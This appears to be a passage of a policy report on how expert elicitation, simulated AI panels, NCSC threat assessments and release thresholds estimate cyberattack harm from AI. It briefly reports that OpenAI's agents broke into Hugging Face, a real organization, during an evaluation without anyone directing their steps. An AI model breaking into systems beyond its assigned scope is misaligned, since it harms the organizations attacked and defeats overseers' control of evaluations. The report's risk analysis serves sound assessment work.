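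## How experts' estimates are collected, and what they say about AI and cyberattacks

An assessor has to ask experts to estimate quantities such as how many people would start hacking if AI made it easy and how much their victims would lose, because nobody can count the first and no benchmark measures the second. Structured expert elicitation is a fixed procedure for collecting and combining experts' numerical estimates. It can reduce the inconsistency that makes unaided judgment less accurate than explicit rules, but it can't supply knowledge that the experts lack.

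### Delphi rounds

The best-known procedure is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe its steps:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator removes the names and circulates a summary of where the experts agree, where they differ, and why the outliers think as they do.
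3. The experts revise their estimates, and the rounds continue until the answers settle.

Anonymity makes it harder for a senior or talkative panelist to sway the others. But panelists may still drift toward the majority without learning anything, so agreement in the last round doesn't prove the panel is right.

Delphi is also slow and can be expensive. Three rounds usually take three to four months, and some experts charge several hundred dollars an hour. An assessment of five US nuclear power plants involved several hundred experts over multiple years. Reactors change little in that time, but at the pace AISI estimated, the length of the hacking tasks that AI models can complete grows by about 80 percent in four months.

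### The IDEA protocol

IDEA, which stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate, is a modified form of the Delphi method. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) chose it for SaferAI's work on cyberattacks.

Experts first investigate the question alone. Each gives four numbers: the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. They then compare and discuss their answers to clear up ambiguous wording and share evidence, but they don't have to reach a consensus. Afterward, each expert privately makes a second estimate, and the organizers combine these mathematically.

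The fourth number, the expert's confidence in the range, is useful because people mean different things by "plausible." Suppose two experts both give a range of 10 to 30 percent, but one is 90 percent confident in it and the other only 60 percent. If the second expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve, their 90 percent range would be about 0 to 40 percent. Without the confidence figure, the organizers would treat the two answers as identical.

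### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA panels usually give every expert the same weight. The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, from 1991, instead gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. Colson and Cooke (2018) explain in *Expert Elicitation* that experts answer these alongside the questions the organizers care about. The test questions come from the experts' own field, and the organizers know the answers or soon will. *Progress with Out of Sample Validation* (Cooke and Colson, 2015) gives about ten as the usual number. According to Research Outreach, a science magazine, the answers often come from official reports that are not yet public, so the experts can't look them up.

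For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5 percent of the time, above the high value 5 percent of the time, and on either side of the middle value equally often. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would match this pattern as badly as the real expert did, or worse. The information score rises as the expert's ranges get narrower. The weights follow this rule:

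Weight ∝ calibration score × information score, or zero if the calibration score is below a cutoff

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to." The organizers scale the weights to add up to 100 percent. The example below uses ten test questions, a cutoff of 0.05, and invented information scores. Its calibration scores assume that the true answers fall evenly above and below each expert's middle values.

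| Expert | True answers inside the 90% range | Calibration score | Information score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 73% |
| B | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 27% |
| C | 4 of 10 | 0.002 | 3.0 | 0% |

Expert C gives the narrowest ranges and would probably sound the most certain in a meeting. If the experts' estimates were weighted equally, C would have as much influence as A.

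The evidence for these weights is fairly good. In 33 professional studies from 2006 to 2015, they outperformed equal weights in all but one. However, researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and to judge the results, which gives performance weights an advantage. It is fairer to set the weights with some of the questions and judge the results on the others. *Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) discusses several attempts to do this. But it is hard to judge an expert from five questions. Someone whose 90 percent ranges contain the truth only 60 percent of the time will still get at least four out of five about a third of the time.

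Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) compared ways of combining experts' answers into a single-number prediction. Combining the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the median improved on a simple average of their medians by 29 percent. Using performance weights instead raised the improvement over that average to 43 percent. Much of the gain therefore came from combining whole distributions instead of averaging medians. If three experts' medians for the number of attackers are 100, 200 and 9,000, for example, the average is 3,100, but the median of their combined distributions will usually be close to 200.

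Critics of the method worry that an expert's good score may be luck, or that the gain doesn't justify the work. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it "fairly demanding." In a case study, the ecologist Victoria Hemming and her colleagues concluded that the main benefit is being able to show which combination of the experts' estimates represents uncertainty best, even if it is the equally weighted one.

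For AI, the hardest problem is finding relevant test questions. An expert who knows last year's ransomware figures well may have no special insight into what a much stronger model would let criminals do.

### SaferAI's pilot

In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate attackers' chances of success from benchmark results. They asked experts about a criminal group attacking a large corporation, but only about the step of developing and deploying malicious software. Professional forecasters had earlier estimated that the group would succeed at this step 25 percent of the time without AI.

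The experts then looked at five challenges from Cybench. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each challenge, the experts estimated the group's chance of success if it had a model that could solve that challenge but nothing harder.

The experts put the chance at 30 to 35 percent with the models of early 2025, which implies an efficacy uplift of 1.2 to 1.4. With a model that saturated Cybench, they put it at 40 to 65 percent, which implies an uplift of 1.6 to 2.6. Claude Mythos Preview had saturated Cybench by April 2026, so the higher range now applies if the experts were right about what Cybench shows.

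The experts disagreed about how much a model that could solve such puzzles would help criminals. On the fourth challenge, the final estimates in one of the workshop's two discussion groups were 55 to 60 percent, while both estimates in the other were 33 percent. The average was 48 percent, which no expert had chosen. The first group reasoned that such a model would help a lot because many criminals have limited skills. The second thought that real malware development involves many connected problems that puzzles leave out, and that few people know how to get good results from a model.

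Discussion had also brought the estimates within each group closer together. Before it, the first group's estimates for the fourth challenge ranged from 40 to 60 percent. The final answers are therefore closer to two independent opinions than to five.

Only seven experts answered every question, and the researchers excluded the responses of two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating. One expert's estimate for the easiest challenge fell from 75 to 30 percent after the discussion. Participants asked how strong the company's defenses were and how much time the criminals had. Some felt pushed to raise their estimates with each challenge because the challenges came in order of difficulty.

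### Nine attack scenarios

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues published a much larger study with nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. The best AI of the time increased the estimated yearly harm in seven of the nine scenarios.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts the researchers approached agreed to take part, and they worked on only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small companies. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of AI capability, so each expert had to make 50 estimates and then revise them in a second round. The process took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five security experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values. The count of seven out of nine scenarios therefore comes mostly from an AI model's estimates.

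AI reduced the estimated harm in the two exceptions, state espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools might slow skilled attackers down or mislead them. But their ranges were also narrower and more symmetrical than those in the no-AI baseline, which removed some of the very high values and lowered the average. The reduction may therefore be partly a side effect of how the model represented uncertainty.

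The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage from each attack, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew when the questions described AI that could solve harder benchmark tasks, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen what criminals would do with such a model. Their disagreement about probabilities did not grow, perhaps because a probability can't exceed 100 percent.

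Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people should if they take their colleagues' views seriously. The correlation averaged 0.38 and ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another. Some experts apparently made almost no allowance for the others being right. One gave an estimate that was a third of the no-AI baseline, seemingly without noticing, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI capability.

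The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and offer the results as a starting point that others can criticize one assumption at a time. The choice of benchmarks is an obvious one to question. The estimates depend on Cybench and BountyBench (a set of 40 real vulnerabilities), but neither tests the ability to deceive people, which several of the scenarios require.

### How uncertainty compounds

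Even good estimates of each factor can give a very uncertain total, because the errors multiply. Suppose the uncertainty in each of the four factors of harm has a standard deviation of 0.5 on a natural logarithmic scale. The 90 percent range for a single factor then runs from about 0.44 to 2.3 times the middle estimate. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the product of all four is:

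√(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5² + 0.5²) = 1.0

The 90 percent range for total harm extends 1.645 standard deviations either side of the middle estimate, which is a factor of about 5.2 (e^1.645). A middle estimate of $10 million therefore has a range of about $1.9 million to $52 million.

It is optimistic to assume that the errors are independent, because an expert who overestimates how much AI helps will probably do so for several factors. If the errors in each pair of factors have a correlation of 0.5, the range widens to about 13 times either way.

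The average is also higher than the median, because the range extends much further in dollars above the median than below it. In the independent case, the average is about 1.65 times the median. Among SaferAI's human experts, the uncertainty was so lopsided that the average total harm was higher than three-quarters of the simulated outcomes. A report that gives only the median would leave out the unlikely disasters that matter most to a government.

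A comparison of estimated total damage with and without AI can be more reliable than either total. If an expert overestimates the damage per attack by the same proportion in both cases, the error cancels out when the assessor divides one total by the other.

### The survey on AI-enabled worms

A worm is a program that copies itself from computer to computer. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), covers worms that destroy or lock data. The two best known, WannaCry and NotPetya, spread in 2017 with exploits that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They conclude that developing exploits this powerful is the main obstacle for other attackers.

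They asked cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, how the risk would change if AI removed the obstacle. In the hypothetical case, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop such exploits within three months. Respondents also had to assume that the model had no safeguards and that anyone could download it.

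| Median estimate for 2026 | No further AI progress | With the new capability |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion in damage, experts | About 12% | 41% |
| The same, superforecasters | About 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all such worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion |

The first wave of the survey, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents: 13 superforecasters and 8 experts. The second, from December 2025 to January 2026, had 13 superforecasters and only 4 experts. The probabilities in the table come from the first wave, so the 41 percent figure is the median answer of at most eight experts. The researchers chose these experts partly because they were easy to reach, and some had also commented on drafts of the report.

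The two groups' probabilities differ by a factor of nearly three, but both groups' estimates of the risk roughly tripled with the new capability, and that ratio is the more useful result. The 41 percent applies only if the capability is widely available without safeguards, so it is not a forecast for the real 2026. GovAI's respondents also never discussed their answers with one another, a step that exposed misunderstandings in SaferAI's pilot.

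### Attack steps or total harm?

SaferAI asks experts about each step of an attack and calculates the total from their answers. An assessor could instead describe an AI model to the experts and ask how much harm attackers will do with it. People who work on these estimates disagree about which method is better.

Experts in SaferAI's workshops said that narrow questions were easier to think about. Halstead and Righetti add that a model with separate parts shows where people disagree and which part a trial could usefully measure. Experts answering a broad question may also imagine different situations. One might picture a bank with a large security team and another a dentist's office, and their answers would differ even if they agreed about AI.

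Supporters of the direct question reply that the parts affect one another, and that mounting losses may lead companies to spend more on defense and governments to intervene. SaferAI's calculations hold defenses constant, but an expert estimating total harm can account for these reactions. The expert can also use everything known about a model, including how it behaves on a cyber range, rather than just a benchmark score.

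Critics also argue that multiplying the parts can hide disagreement. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how the steps combine. The organizers decide this when they choose the formula, so the calculated total doesn't reflect that disagreement.

The dispute is about whether experts can combine the parts in their heads better than a simplified formula can. Older research found that breaking a question into parts improves accuracy in some cases. Halstead and Righetti also cite evidence that when data is scarce, simple models usually forecast as well as complex ones, or better. This evidence supports using a few broad factors rather than dozens of detailed steps.

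GovAI's survey used both approaches, and its results suggest that the wording of a direct question strongly affects the answers. Halstead and Righetti used respondents' baseline estimates of the chance of a $10 billion attack to calculate the expected yearly damage from a first major worm. The medians were $2.4 billion for experts and about $1 billion for superforecasters, not far from the historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. When the same people estimated the damage from all such worms, the medians were $15 billion and $10 billion. The second question covers more attacks, but Halstead and Righetti considered its answers implausible because a few very large attacks should account for most of the damage.

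Very small probabilities may explain much of the gap. To estimate the total, respondents gave a probability for each range of damage, and the median expert gave 0.095 percent to damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion. That range alone adds between $1 billion and $9.5 billion to the expected damage. Few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance, but choosing one over the other here could change the total by several billion dollars.

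An assessor can ask experts about the parts and the total separately, then use each method to check the other. If the answers are far apart, either the formula leaves out something important or the experts have misjudged the total. Asking them to explain the gap should help show which.

### Simulated panels

Lorenz and Fritz tested whether AI models could replace the human experts in a Delphi study. They gave a model five roles, such as malware analyst and compliance officer, and also had it play the facilitator.

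The researchers tested the panels by hiding one AI agent's score on a benchmark and asking the panel to predict it from the other agents' scores. On three cybersecurity benchmarks, the predictions of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. Their average error was about 4.5 to 6 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for always guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the agents and the benchmark, the correlation on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22, so the panels had relied on prior information about particular models.

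This is good evidence that the panels can predict benchmark scores, but only weak evidence that they can predict crime. Scores for similar agents are an unusually good guide to a benchmark score, but an assessor has nothing comparable for estimating how many people will take up ransomware. The simulated experts were also overconfident. Depending on the benchmark, their plausible ranges contained the true score only 39 to 80 percent of the time.

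For questions without known answers, the researchers compared the simulated panels with human ones by repeating SaferAI's pilot, in which the two human groups had differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from the more worried group by 5 points. Opus 4.1's panel differed from that group by 12.8 points and gave higher estimates of risk.

SaferAI's simulated experts matched the human panel less closely on quantities. Their estimates were up to 70 percent lower, and the difference in total risk could exceed a factor of ten. But when Lorenz and Fritz repeated that exercise, Opus 4.1's estimates of the number of attackers were higher than the humans' for the more capable AI systems. The direction of the error evidently depends on the model, so an assessor can't correct for it with a fixed adjustment.

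Five roles played by one model also provide less variety than five people. Different roles played by the same model gave answers 2.4 percentage points apart in the first round and 0.5 points apart after discussion. For different models playing the same role, the gap was 4.8 points at first and 4.4 points after discussion. A simulated panel should therefore include several models, and its agreement in the final round is a poor measure of how certain the answer is.

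The clearest advantage of simulated panels is that researchers can rerun them. In one task, most of the simulated experts estimated the average ransom across all victims, although the question was about the amount paid by victims who pay. Lorenz and Fritz found the mistake in the written reasoning, reworded the question and repeated the task. GPT-5.1's answers then came within 6 percent of the human median. An agency could likewise rerun a panel to update an assessment on the day a new model comes out, and save its human experts for the questions on which the simulated panels disagree.

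### Forecasts of cybercrime losses

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asks directly about total harm and uses a measurable criterion. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked AI experts to forecast the losses that cybercrime victims would report to the FBI, which totaled nearly $21 billion in 2025. The experts made separate forecasts for slow AI progress, in which AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and for rapid progress, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans.

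| Median expert forecast of losses reported to the FBI | 2026 | 2028 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | $25 billion | $35 billion | $46 billion |
| Rapid AI progress | $31 billion | $50 billion | $70 billion |

By 2031, losses would be 52 percent higher with rapid progress than with slow progress. The forecasts imply growth of about 22 percent a year from 2025 to 2031 with rapid progress, and about 14 percent with slow progress. From 2022 to 2025, reported losses grew by about 27 percent a year, from $10.3 billion to nearly $21 billion. The median expert therefore expects losses to grow more slowly than they have recently, even if AI comes to match the best humans. There may be good reasons for this, such as better fraud prevention, but if the recent trend continued, losses would reach about $88 billion in 2031. The experts gave a one-in-four chance that losses would reach $93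 billion or more with rapid progress.

These forecasts are better evidence about fraud than about break-ins. Many respondents expected most of the increase to come from deception, including faked voices and videos and messages written for a particular victim. The FBI's total is little help in judging whether AI agents can take over company networks.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Few forecasting questions about AI and cyberattacks have been resolved so far. One is the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025). For this question, 67 people estimated the probability that such an attack would disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 1, 2026. Their final combined estimate was 4 percent, and no qualifying attack happened.

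The crowd was right, but the result is weak evidence of skill. A forecaster who said 20 percent would also have expected the answer to be no, and the outcome favors 4 percent over 20 percent by a ratio of only 0.96 to 0.80, or 1.2 to 1. The crowd made its final forecast at the end of the period, when little time remained for an attack. The question also excluded criminals and pure espionage, which together account for most of the AI-assisted attacks that investigators have described.

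Experts seem to have underestimated AI's abilities. In the summer of 2025, the median expert in GovAI's survey expected AI to bring powerful exploits within reach of moderately skilled hackers in 2031 or 2032, and the median superforecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the report gives both years for each group). After Mythos Preview, Halstead and Righetti wrote that these forecasts "now appear conservative." They did not think AI had reached the threshold, partly because no version without strong safeguards was publicly available. AISI also underestimated AI when it expected its Zero Energy range to stay difficult for some time.

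The experts who expected capabilities to progress slowly have forecast poorly, while the one crowd that thought serious harm was unlikely was right. Both results are consistent with attackers taking time to adopt new AI capabilities, but one resolved question about harm is far too little evidence to establish a pattern.

Many of the most important estimates can never be checked. GovAI's figure of 41 percent is conditional on a study from the end of 2025 finding a particular result, and no study reported that result. SaferAI's success rates describe typical attackers using a hypothetical model, so no single event can prove them wrong. Murray and colleagues acknowledge in their methodology paper that little data exists to validate such estimates. As a rough check, they suggest that researchers review a model if it predicts ten times the damage and losses hardly change.

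Nobody can yet say which experts on the SaferAI and GovAI panels deserve the most trust. Test questions would help, but none of the panels reported using them to score or weight its members. The pilot averaged the experts' answers, the December study gave each expert equal weight, and GovAI reported medians. GovAI's superforecasters had a strong record on geopolitical questions, but that skill may or may not carry over to questions about exploits.

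An agency with unpublished incident data could fill this gap by asking experts what share of last quarter's intrusions began with a known weakness, how long the typical intruder went unnoticed, or how many organizations the busiest group attacked. It could also ask which of several new models will complete a cyber range that nobody has run them on yet. Ten such questions would take an expert perhaps an hour. Each would be close to what the panel has to judge, and the agency would have the answers within weeks.

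## How threat assessments and policy have used the evidence

The NCSC has issued formal assessments of AI-assisted attacks since January 2024. Like the estimates from expert panels, these are expert judgments. But the NCSC attaches a standard probability word to most of them and usually gives a date, so readers can check how some have turned out.

### The NCSC's probability words

UK intelligence analysts share a scale called the PHIA probability yardstick, after the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, which gives each term a range:

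| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to 5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95% or more |

On this scale, "realistic possibility" means a chance just below even, though it may sound like a smaller risk. Events that analysts call "unlikely" should happen about 30 percent of the time, so one such event doesn't prove them wrong.

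### The forecasts of 2024 and 2025

In *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published in January 2024, the NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. It considered more advanced uses unlikely before 2025. It assumed there would be no major breakthrough in AI during those two years, and warned that this assumption needed regular review.

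The agency also estimated uplift for three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. It expected the least skilled to gain most in deceiving people, with "significant uplift" from a low base. It expected them to gain nothing in lateral movement (getting from one machine to others inside a network), where it expected even the most capable states to gain very little. The agency gave these estimates in words, not numbers, so nobody can compare them directly with RAND's percentage points.

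The judgment about lateral movement has proved the least accurate. In 2025, within the forecast period, Anthropic reported that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work in a state-sponsored campaign. If that estimate is even roughly right, the group gained more than a little from AI. Artex, which lets unskilled people carry out much of an intrusion, appeared after the period ended, so it doesn't count against the forecast, but anyone still relying on the 2024 grades would underestimate what novices can do.

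The NCSC's incident counts neither confirm nor refute the forecast of more attacks. The NCSC wrote in 2024 that rises in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would show that attackers were using AI effectively. Its annual reviews counted 89 nationally significant incidents in the year to August 2024 and 204 in the following year. Constantin (2026) reports in *NCSC annual review* that the count for the year to August 2026 was 80, a fall of about 60 percent, although AI models had improved throughout. Counts this small can change because of a few busy criminal groups or a change in how officials classify cases.

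The next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. The NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would let more states and criminals break into systems, and almost certain that AI would help attackers use known weaknesses. It noted that the time between the disclosure of a weakness and its first use in attacks had already shrunk to days.

Its most important judgment for the later debate was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely to be developed by 2027 and that skilled people would have to stay involved. Two events in 2026 put this in doubt. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation without anyone directing their steps, and in December, AISI reported results from Zero Energy.

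Whether the forecast failed depends on what the NCSC meant by "advanced" and "development," terms it didn't define. Hugging Face is a real organization, but most of the models that reached real systems that summer got in by basic means. The attacks on Zero Energy were sophisticated, but the network was simulated and had no active defenders. The forecast failed if a demonstration is enough, but it arguably still stands if the test is an advanced attack by a criminal or a spy.

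Even if the forecast clearly failed, that would be only weak evidence that the NCSC was poorly calibrated, since it had given the "unlikely" outcome a chance of roughly one in three. The greater danger was that readers would plan as if "unlikely" meant "impossible." The NCSC had also warned in the same assessment that technical surprise was likely.

The NCSC's assessments all draw on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and public sources. The agency doesn't explain how much weight each source received or how its analysts combined them. In Meehl's terms, this is clinical judgment with a standardized vocabulary. Outsiders can't tell whether a judgment rests on secret incident reports, test results or an analyst's general impression, so they can't update it when its basis changes.

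### November and December 2026

The NCSC extended its forecasts to 2028 in *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* and in its annual review, both published in November 2026. It judged that attackers were highly likely to use AI-powered malicious software in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. It also judged that China, Russia and other states were highly likely to use AI routinely in cyber operations for geopolitical ends.

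According to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), the NCSC still considered AI more likely to extend existing techniques than to find new weaknesses. A week earlier, organizations had rushed to install updates after AI-assisted research uncovered two critical flaws in a programming language that about 70 percent of websites depend on. AI can evidently find important new weaknesses, but the NCSC's judgment can still be right, because attackers have little reason to look for new weaknesses while the old ones work.

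Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, was less precise in his speech. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) quotes him as seeing "a real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents in the coming months. "Real prospect" isn't on the yardstick, and Horne gave no figure for an unprecedented rise, so nobody will be able to score his warning the way they could score a formal judgment.

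Four weeks later, the NCSC responded to Zero Energy with a blog post, which KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* describes in detail. The NCSC called the result a significant step up in capability, but said it did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-protected organization. The NCSC considered it "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of UK company networks, especially those that fall short of the government's basic security standards. It added that defenders could probably detect such attacks.

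In this estimate, "possible – perhaps likely" could mean anything from a small chance to 75 percent, and "a proportion" could mean 2 percent of networks or 60. The post was a quick response to a single test rather than a formal assessment, which may explain the looser wording. But it was also the document with the most demanding recommendations for organizations, including updating internet-facing systems within hours.

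The post did make one forecast that people can check soon. The NCSC expects open-weight models to reach comparable hacking ability during 2027, because AISI has found that they trail the leading models by four to six months. If that lag is counted from OpenAI's release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, it would end between March and May 2027.

The NCSC also warned that any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date. That would include its own assessment of May 2025, which was meant to last until 2027.

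| Assessment | Forecast | Probability word | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Almost certain | Plausible, but no count isolates the effect of AI |
| January 2024 | Attackers make more advanced use of AI before 2025 | Unlikely | Held, as far as public records show |
| May 2025 | More groups gain AI-enabled intrusion tools by 2027 | Highly likely | Held; criminals and states use Artex worldwide |
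| May 2025 | AI helps skilled attackers find and use unknown weaknesses | Highly likely | Early support |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks by 2027 | Unlikely | Overtaken in tests, disputed for real attacks |
| November 2026 | Ransomware attack with AI-powered malware on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |
| November 2026 | States routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

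The early support in the fourth row comes from Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams*, which reports that Google disrupted the first attack campaign to use an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown weakness.

The NCSC has been right about the direction of change and about attackers' preference for familiar methods. It was less accurate about how quickly AI would be able to work without people. GovAI's experts had erred in the same direction.

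### The International AI Safety Report

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February. They concluded that AI systems could help with many parts of an attack but could not reliably carry out a long one unaided, because the systems lost track of their progress and failed to recover from simple errors. The experts were also unsure whether AI had made attacks more common or more severe overall.

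Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones but failed most of its attempts, so a careful reader could still have called AI unreliable. The Astra models' results on Zero Energy then left little doubt that AI could reliably attack networks without active defenders.

The report's conclusion fairly described the models of late 2025, but using it as a forecast would be a mistake because it has no end date and no estimate of how quickly the obstacles might disappear. The uncertainty about overall harm lasted much longer. Stronger models could overturn a judgment about capability within weeks, but harm also depends on how quickly attackers and defenders change their habits.

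### If-then rules

AI companies have to decide how to release a model before anyone has used it in an attack. Several use if-then rules, which require the company to add safeguards or restrict access if a model reaches a stated capability. Setting these rules in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient test result when a release is due.

OpenAI's framework has two capability levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. OpenAI must then have sufficient safeguards before releasing it. At the Critical level, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

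In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, became the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. The company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold, but could not rule it out. A company that acts whenever it can't rule out a danger will have more false alarms and fewer misses than one that waits for proof, even if both use the same written threshold.

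Anthropic followed similar reasoning when it gave only selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability. It could not have based the decision on incident records, since no attacker had used the model.

Restricting access gives defenders extra time, but probably not much. A commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank, argues that capabilities like those of Mythos are likely to spread, noting that OpenAI had already introduced a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and that the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group had reported significant progress. A head start of several months helps only if defenders use it, and developers were slow to fix the flaws that Mythos found.

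The main strength of if-then rules is that a company can apply them within days, using tests it can run itself. But a threshold may have little connection to harm. For example, "reasonably well-protected" could cover defenses as different as those of Zero Energy and Irregular's hardened targets. The rules also stop distinguishing between models once most models pass the test. And the company usually chooses the threshold, runs the test and judges the result itself.

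### Thresholds based on estimated harm

A harm threshold limits how much extra damage a model may cause, for example to £100 million a year. Google DeepMind's uplift-based threshold partly takes this approach. Such harm is difficult to estimate before a model is released.

One proposal is to use a Bayesian network, a diagram that links uncertain facts and gives the probability of each one depending on the facts that lead to it. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that attackers will get a new model without its safeguards. There is also a 30 percent chance that the model's success on cyber ranges will carry over to defended networks. If attackers get the model, the extra harm will be £2 billion a year if its success carries over and £200 million if it doesn't. If they don't get it, the extra harm is negligible. These figures are invented. The network gives:

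Expected extra harm = 0.2 × (0.3 × £2 billion + 0.7 × £200 million) = £148 million

This is above the £100 million limit, so the company may not release the model as planned. It can then see what would change the answer:

| Change | Expected extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | £148 million |
| Better safeguards halve the chance that attackers get the model | £74 million |
| A test with active defenders cuts the chance of carry-over to 10% | £76 million |
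| The company publishes the model's weights, so attackers certainly get it | £740 million |

An if-then rule based only on the cyber range result would trigger to the same degree in all four cases. The network accounts for safeguards, defenders and the form of release, and it shows which further test would be most useful.

The expected-harm calculation is weak because nobody can measure most of its inputs. If the company put the chance of carry-over at 15 percent instead of 30, the expected harm would fall to £94 million and the release could go ahead. A company that wants to release a model has a strong reason to prefer the lower number, and outsiders would struggle to prove it wrong.

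The two approaches can be combined. A test result could automatically trigger strict safeguards, which the company could relax only after an outside reviewer accepted an estimate that expected harm was below the limit. The safeguards would then take effect quickly, and uncertainty about harm would favor caution over release.

### When protection is worth its cost

Organizations that defend themselves have a similar problem, but they often don't need a precise estimate. Suppose protection costs C and prevents a loss of L, which would otherwise happen with probability p. Without protection, the expected loss is p × L. Protection is therefore worth buying when:

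p > C ÷ L

This is called the cost-loss rule. If a company can spend £2 million to prevent a £50 million loss, the threshold is 4 percent. An expert who puts the chance of the attack at 5 percent and another who puts it at 30 percent disagree sixfold, but both should advise the company to buy. Their disagreement matters at some prices and not at others:

| Cost of protection | Threshold | Expert who says 5% | Expert who says 30% |
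|---|---|---|---|
| £2 million | 4% | Buy | Buy |
| £10 million | 20% | Don't buy | Buy |
| £20 million | 40% | Don't buy | Don't buy |

If the protection costs £10 million, it is worth paying to find out which expert is right. Suppose the company thinks each is equally likely to be correct. The average probability is then 17.5 percent, so without more information the company should not buy the protection, and its expected loss is £8.75 million. If a study could first settle which expert is right, the company would buy only if it was the second. Its expected cost would then be £6.25 million, the average of £2.5 million and £10 million, so the study is worth up to £2.5 million. At the other two prices the study is worth nothing, because its result would not change the company's decision.

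L is the loss the protection prevents, which may be less than the whole loss. If the £2 million system stops only 60 percent of attacks, it prevents £30 million of the £50 million loss on average. The threshold then rises to 6.7 percent, so the expert who puts the probability at 5 percent should now advise against the system.

The probability in the rule covers every attack that the protection would stop, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A company that already faces a 10 percent yearly chance of a £50 million attack should buy the £2 million system even if AI adds no risk. How much AI raises the risk matters for a company just below the 4 percent threshold. If its chance without AI is 3 percent, a skeptic who thinks AI multiplies that by 1.2 gets 3.6 percent and advises against buying, while someone who thinks AI doubles it gets 6 percent and advises buying.

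This helps explain why the NCSC's December advice was mostly old advice with shorter deadlines. Many organizations already had good reason, based on incident records, to remove unused systems from the internet and install updates promptly, so benchmark results could only strengthen the case for doing so.

A company that one large loss would bankrupt should act at a lower probability than C ÷ L. Companies also tend to count only their own losses. Jaguar Land Rover reported about £196 million in direct costs from the 2025 attack on its systems. The attack also hit its suppliers and, according to the NCSC, contributed to UK growth of just 0.1 percent in one quarter. If an attack that costs a company £50 million costs the whole country £250 million, a £10 million system is worthwhile for the country at a probability of 4 percent, but for the company only at 20 percent. Between those two probabilities,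 there is a case for regulation or public money.

### Capability tests or incident data?

People who want capability tests to lead policy argue that tests give earlier warnings and that defenses take time to build. The events of 2026 support them. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in April, and on November 24 the NCSC reported a rise in AI-assisted attacks that it dated from September. Someone who acted on the test result would have had about five months to prepare before the rise began, whereas the incident report came after it had started.

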